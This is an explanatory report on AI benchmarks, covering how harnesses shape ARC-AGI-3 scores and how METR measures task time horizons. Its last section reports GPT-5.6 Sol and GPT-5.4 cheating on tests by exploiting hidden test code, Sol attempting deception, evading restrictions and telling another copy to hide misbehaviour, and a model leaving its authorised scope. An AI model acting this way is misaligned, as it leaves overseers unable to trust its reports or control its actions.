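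With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. Even with no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort under the Standard harness, as the news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from a better record of the game itself.

With the Standard harness, Astra depended on its notes, and it invented a shorthand for each game. In a game with extending arms, for example, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the arms. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and packed in more information.

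With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize set this baseline at the median of the people who completed each level, which is easier to beat than the second-best of ten people. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

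OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including one by TNW, which later corrected the comparison. Under the same Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. This is still a large improvement, and it shows that the model mattered as well as the memory. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol had reached only 38.3%, though on the public games.

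None of these gains involved a new tool. Astra and Sol could not run code or search the web under either harness. The harness fetched old reasoning and wrote the summaries automatically, so the models did not call a program for either.

### Programs written for each game

Code execution came from outside teams. *PRO-LONG*, a harness that *PRO-LONG* (2026) introduces, gives a coding agent a complete log of everything it has seen and done in the game, which it can search by writing programs. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon, later adopted the design, and its published code shows how a turn works:

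1. The harness saves the current grid in one file and adds it to the end of a log file.
2. The model searches the log, writes scripts to test its ideas, and runs them.
3. It writes a list of moves to a third file.
4. The harness plays those moves, logs what happens, and calls the model again.

Models that had scored close to zero did far better with PRO-LONG. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.25% on the official test in March, reached 42.4%, and GPT-5.5 reached 41.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 97.4%, counting the better of two runs. Outside teams work with the public games, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the official ones, but the choice of games doesn't explain differences of 40 points.

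The ability to run code explains only part of this. *PRO-LONG* compares the harness with the same coding agent without the log, and the log added 18 points. Scores rose as the researchers gave the model more powerful ways to search the log with code, but separate note-taking tools added little. The log helped most in games where the current grid doesn't show how the game works and the player has to look back at what happened earlier. In these games, then, much of the code interpreter's value came from letting the model search a complete memory for details it hadn't known were important when it first saw them.

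ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG and described what Astra built, but gave no score. Astra wrote its own programs for each game, including models of the rules, parsers that turned the grid into objects, and planners that searched for a sequence of moves. In one game, a maze with guards, Astra began with `maze_solver.py`, wrote `combat_solver.py` when it learned how fighting worked, and added `patrol_solver.py` for guards that move. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared its predictions with what happened. This goes further than Voyager's skill library, because Astra had to work out the rules that its programs described, while Voyager wrote programs to act in a game whose rules GPT-4 already knew.

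Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made this way of working compulsory. Their harness, Schema, has the model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against the history and plan inside it. With results for Schema, there are three scores for Sol on the public games:

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Tools | Score (%) |
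|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | None | 13.3 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction, run by OpenAI | None | 38.3 |
| Schema, run by its developers | Code execution | 95.4 |

Better memory accounts for the first 25 points. The next 57 come from a combination of changes. Schema adds code execution and a procedure that people designed for games like these. Also, when Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran that game again at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize has not verified the score.

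*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by Strands Agents, claims an even higher score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the official test. The model had only basic tools for running commands, searching text and editing files, and it wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, or about 29 per game. Strands Agents is promoting its own product, but the score is plausible given the PRO-LONG results. It describes the harness as the one developers use every day, which needs some qualification because the published code includes tools and a working method taken from PRO-LONG.

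Some setups remove the difficulty the benchmark was meant to measure. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports 96.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller Google model, after it read manuals written by a GPT-5.6 agent that had already beaten the games. Gemini therefore didn't have to discover the rules itself. The result is a good demonstration of one model teaching another, but it provides little evidence of how Gemini would handle a game nobody had played.

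### What the human players had

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for experience or skill at puzzles. They played with buttons and a keyboard that offered the same actions the models get, and they had no code interpreter or scratchpad.

| Player | Memory between moves | Code |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their own | No |
| Model, Standard harness | Notes it chose to write, and recent moves | No |
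| Model, Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with summaries of older parts | No |
| Model, PRO-LONG | A complete log that it can search | Yes |

ARC Prize therefore treats PRO-LONG's results as the combined performance of a model and its tools. It defends having two harnesses of its own because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through one shared interface and leaves each model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

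OpenAI argues that no benchmark measures a model in isolation, because whoever builds the test harness must choose whether to keep or discard the model's earlier reasoning. Its models are trained to build on that reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex preserve it. OpenAI therefore recommends testing models with the settings that customers use.

OpenAI has the better case on memory. The human players could remember their earlier thinking, so a harness that erases a model's thoughts after every move gives it a handicap that no person had. The adapter is closer to the human conditions, even if a compacted transcript isn't much like a person's memory. The same argument doesn't extend to letting models use code, because the human players didn't have it.

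But the Standard harness also measures how well a model picks out the few facts worth recording, a skill that helps when memory is limited, as it eventually is in any long task. It is the only one of these setups that allows a direct comparison between companies, because all their models use the same interface.

### Scores after September

By the end of the year, the adapter had stopped separating the best models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December, in per cent:

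| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported. With the adapter, it is only 2.5 points ahead of Argon. Under the Standard harness, the gap between them is more than 20 points, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores higher than both. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%; entries in that competition have to run offline. Alexis Fox and colleagues took first prize for a paper on letting a model search its complete history with code, the approach PRO-LONG uses.

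High scores on hidden games don't guarantee that a model can learn any new game equally well. Opus 5 and later models came out after ARC-AGI-3's format was public, so their developers could have trained them on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence for this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

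ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a benchmark. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

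## How long a task successive models complete, 2023 to 2026

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model needs to finish a game. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can finish, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

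A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it would take a person. The model doesn't work alone for two hours, and usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

### From human working times to a success curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time each task takes a person. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{2\times 8}=4$ hours, while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates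 or times from its own quality checks.

These people don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who works on the same program every day might need much less time.

Each model runs in a harness that lets it execute commands and code in the task's environment, read the output and continue for many steps, up to a limit on tokens and time. The human testers generally get the same instructions and resources. METR uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose the harness, which may be a simple ReAct loop or a commercial coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. The model then attempts every task in the main set six times.

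The last stage fits a curve to the results. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $t$ is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success can be written as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

When $t=h$, this gives a success rate of one half. The slope $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta=0.6$, a model would complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

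A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely among tasks of that length. In METR's data on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-4o had been similarly uneven across the shop tasks in τ-bench.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

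In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first four figures below come from that release.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
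| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every four and a half months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. METR's own fit gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The original paper, which covered models since 2019, gave about seven months.

The individual estimates are much less certain than they look in the table. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Mythos Preview the interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An evaluation on the original suite put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which contains the original estimates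 for both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

The same model's measured horizon also changes with the task suite. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the original suite and 214 on the new one, while Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore about 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original suite and 1.5 times on the new one.

#### The correction of March 2026

In March, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in the regularisation of its curves. Regularisation is a penalty that discourages extreme values when software fits a curve to limited data. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the fix.

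A small change in slope can have an effect of this size. Suppose a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks and few of the available tasks are longer. With $\beta=0.5$, the curve reaches 50% at about 12.9 hours. With $\beta=0.6$, it reaches 50% at 10.6 hours, which is 18% lower. The slope matters less for an older model because many tasks fall on both sides of its 50% point. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut removes about six weeks of growth, so the correction did not undo the long-term trend.

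#### The ceiling at 16 hours

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Thirty-one take at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of these. Both the model's success rate and the task lengths are therefore poorly known for the longest tasks. Beyond that range, the 50% point depends on extending the curve past nearly all the data.

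METR's curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI each time the human time doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on the 228 tasks. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

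On Fithian's reading, GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) are closer in ability than the seventeenfold difference suggests, because most of the gap lies in the flat stretch. The twelvefold rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 lies outside it, so his correction reduces the early growth more than the growth of 2025 and 2026.

#### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks that need judgement.

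In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a check on the result, and no program can check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

### Half the time or four times in five

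Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

| Model and task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original suite | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, larger suite | At least 16 h | About 4 h |

The two figures for GPT-5 come from a forum post by tdko, and the two for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The four-hour figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which criticizes such charts.

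If a model had the same small chance of error throughout every task, as the step-accuracy formula assumes, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the actual estimate. Tasks of the same length evidently vary widely in difficulty, and a model that completes some five-hour tasks still fails some half-hour tasks.

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. The Decoder concludes that Opus 4.5 was mainly better at longer tasks. The curve fitting may explain part of this pattern, because a single slope has to describe tasks that last seconds and tasks that last hours. A few failures on very short tasks flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon.

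In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responds to people who thought Mythos Preview had outgrown METR's test. He objects that a chart built on 50% success does not address reliability at all, and notes that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. METR partly answers this objection on its page, where it reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and that it therefore expects horizons at stricter levels to follow the same trend.

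METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. In the earlier example, with a two-hour horizon and $\beta=0.6$, the curve predicts 80% success at 24 minutes and 99% at about 36 seconds. At 99%, one faulty task could change the result. METR's expectation is a reasonable guess about the trend, but nobody has measured horizons at the level of reliability that matters most to someone who can't check the work.

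### Better tools or better reasoning

Marcus also argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from code interpreters, automatic checks and harnesses rather than from larger models. METR's series can't confirm or refute this, because every model in it had tools.

Access to tools can't by itself explain a horizon of 12 hours, because GPT-4 could also run code and its horizon was only 3.5 minutes. A newer model might reason better, use the same tools better, recover from more of its errors, or benefit from a better harness. METR's explanation combines several of these factors, but the horizon doesn't measure how much each contributed.

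When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it changed both the tasks and the harness, the software that runs the tests. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals, which is weak evidence that the harness does not have a large effect. Those intervals are wide, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

A model that can't run commands can't edit a file or train a network, so without tools it would fail most of METR's tasks however well it reasoned. Comparing its results with and without tools would therefore be a poor measure of how much the tools contribute. It would be more informative to remove one thing at a time, for example by letting the model write and save code but hiding the output, or by deleting its record of earlier steps. METR's series includes no such test, but the ARC-AGI-3 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol did this for memory, and keeping the model's earlier reasoning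 nearly tripled its score without adding a tool.

Other researchers have measured the time horizon of models that must answer without written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra on the problems from *Think Fast*. It estimates a 50% horizon of between 8 minutes and one hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with a little over 3 minutes for earlier frontier models. *Think Fast* had predicted from data up to April 2026 that the no-CoT horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

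Astra solves nearly all the problems in that suite, so the estimate is rough, and the problems differ from METR's long software tasks. Still, the result is evidence against attributing recent progress mainly to the tools and scaffolding around the model, because Astra improved several-fold in a test where it could not write out its reasoning.

### From test tasks to working days

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. Software scores every result, which favours tasks with a fixed form of answer. None of the tasks involves other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for mistakes. An agent that breaks something in a test can usually try again, which wouldn't be possible after deleting a real customer's records.

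A model that can't do a tidy eight-hour task is unlikely to manage an untidy one, so the time horizon has some bearing on work. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers is too strong if it means that there is no connection. But a model that can do the tidy task may still fail at the untidy one. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

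The horizon also depends on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which included self-driving and operating computers through their screens, found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

Results on computer-use tests depend heavily on the scoring rule. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Partial scoring makes the same performance look better because it gives credit for each part of a task that a model gets right. A model that did nine of the ten parts of every task correctly would score 90% under partial scoring and zero for full completion. Partial scores help developers track gradual improvement, but a user whose expense claim lists the wrong bank account would care about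 full completion.

METR has tried to measure open-ended research in money instead of hours. Its expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the person becomes cheaper than the agent. METR tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

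Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress once METR checked for random variation, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR had seen before that agents often beat people on small, cheap tasks, then fall behind as the budget and the difficulty grow.

#### A port in 11 days and agents at OpenAI

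Long projects with AI can still succeed when a person directs them. In 2026, AI agents working under one engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. A port suits agents well because they can check the new program against the original at every step. One project chosen because it succeeded doesn't give a success rate, and it doesn't show what the agents would have produced without the engineer.

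OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, 35% when launching one, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

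In September OpenAI said that over half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A successful result in ordinary use is therefore often the work of both a person and an agent, and the agent may have been stuck or making mistakes before the person stepped in. METR found a similar division of labour at Anthropic in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that human researchers were still in control there, and that most of the acceleration in development came from using AI as a research assistant.

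#### Naam's 16 minutes

Naam's results from the same kind of data are much less impressive. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

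Naam's estimate is compatible with OpenAI's headline, since the two mostly describe different points on the same curve of success rate against task length. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is somewhere around two hours, or about eight times Naam's 80% horizon. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons was even larger for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks.

Naam reports that the task length projected from METR's chart is 33 times the 16 minutes found in real work at OpenAI, which implies a projection of nearly nine hours at 80% success. METR has not measured such a value, which comes from a rule of thumb that converts scores on a general capability index into time horizons. The four hours for Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although the two figures are for different models.

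Part of that factor comes from a difference in how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. The rest may reflect how messy real tasks are. Researchers also choose which tasks to give their agents, and they probably hand over harder or vaguer work of the same nominal length as the agents improve. OpenAI's figures would then understate progress.

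Naam is right that METR's horizon isn't the length of job an employer can delegate without checking the work. He is less convincing when he argues that progress is much slower than the benchmark suggests. That argument relies on a few months of data at the 80% success level, while the success rate of OpenAI's models on the longest tasks in the table rose from 13% to 35% in seven months.

### Success by breaking the rules

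A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 gave three very different estimates from one set of runs, because the model often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a forbidden method, to get a better result. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

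| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates differ so much because there are few long tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on four and fails four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so the 50% point moves beyond the length of those tasks only if cheating counts as success. For Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long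 tasks.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had shown the same problem on a smaller scale. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that its horizon was 5.7 hours under the usual rules and 13 hours when exploits counted.

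METR's usual rule is the right one for someone who wants the work done, because a person who asks for a faster program has no use for one that only produces a false timing. As a measure of ability, though, 11.3 hours may be too low. Finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill, and a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been there. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

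METR's reviewers use keyword searches and language models to find runs that may involve cheating, then read those runs themselves. An employer may have only the finished work. If an agent deletes files it was told to leave alone and then produces a program that passes every test, checking the program won't reveal the deletion. A person could catch it by reading the agent's log, but that would use up some of the time the agent saved.

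More capable models do not necessarily behave better. Based on incidents that OpenAI shared, METR reports that Sol tried to deceive people or get around restrictions at a higher rate, and that in some cases it tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.
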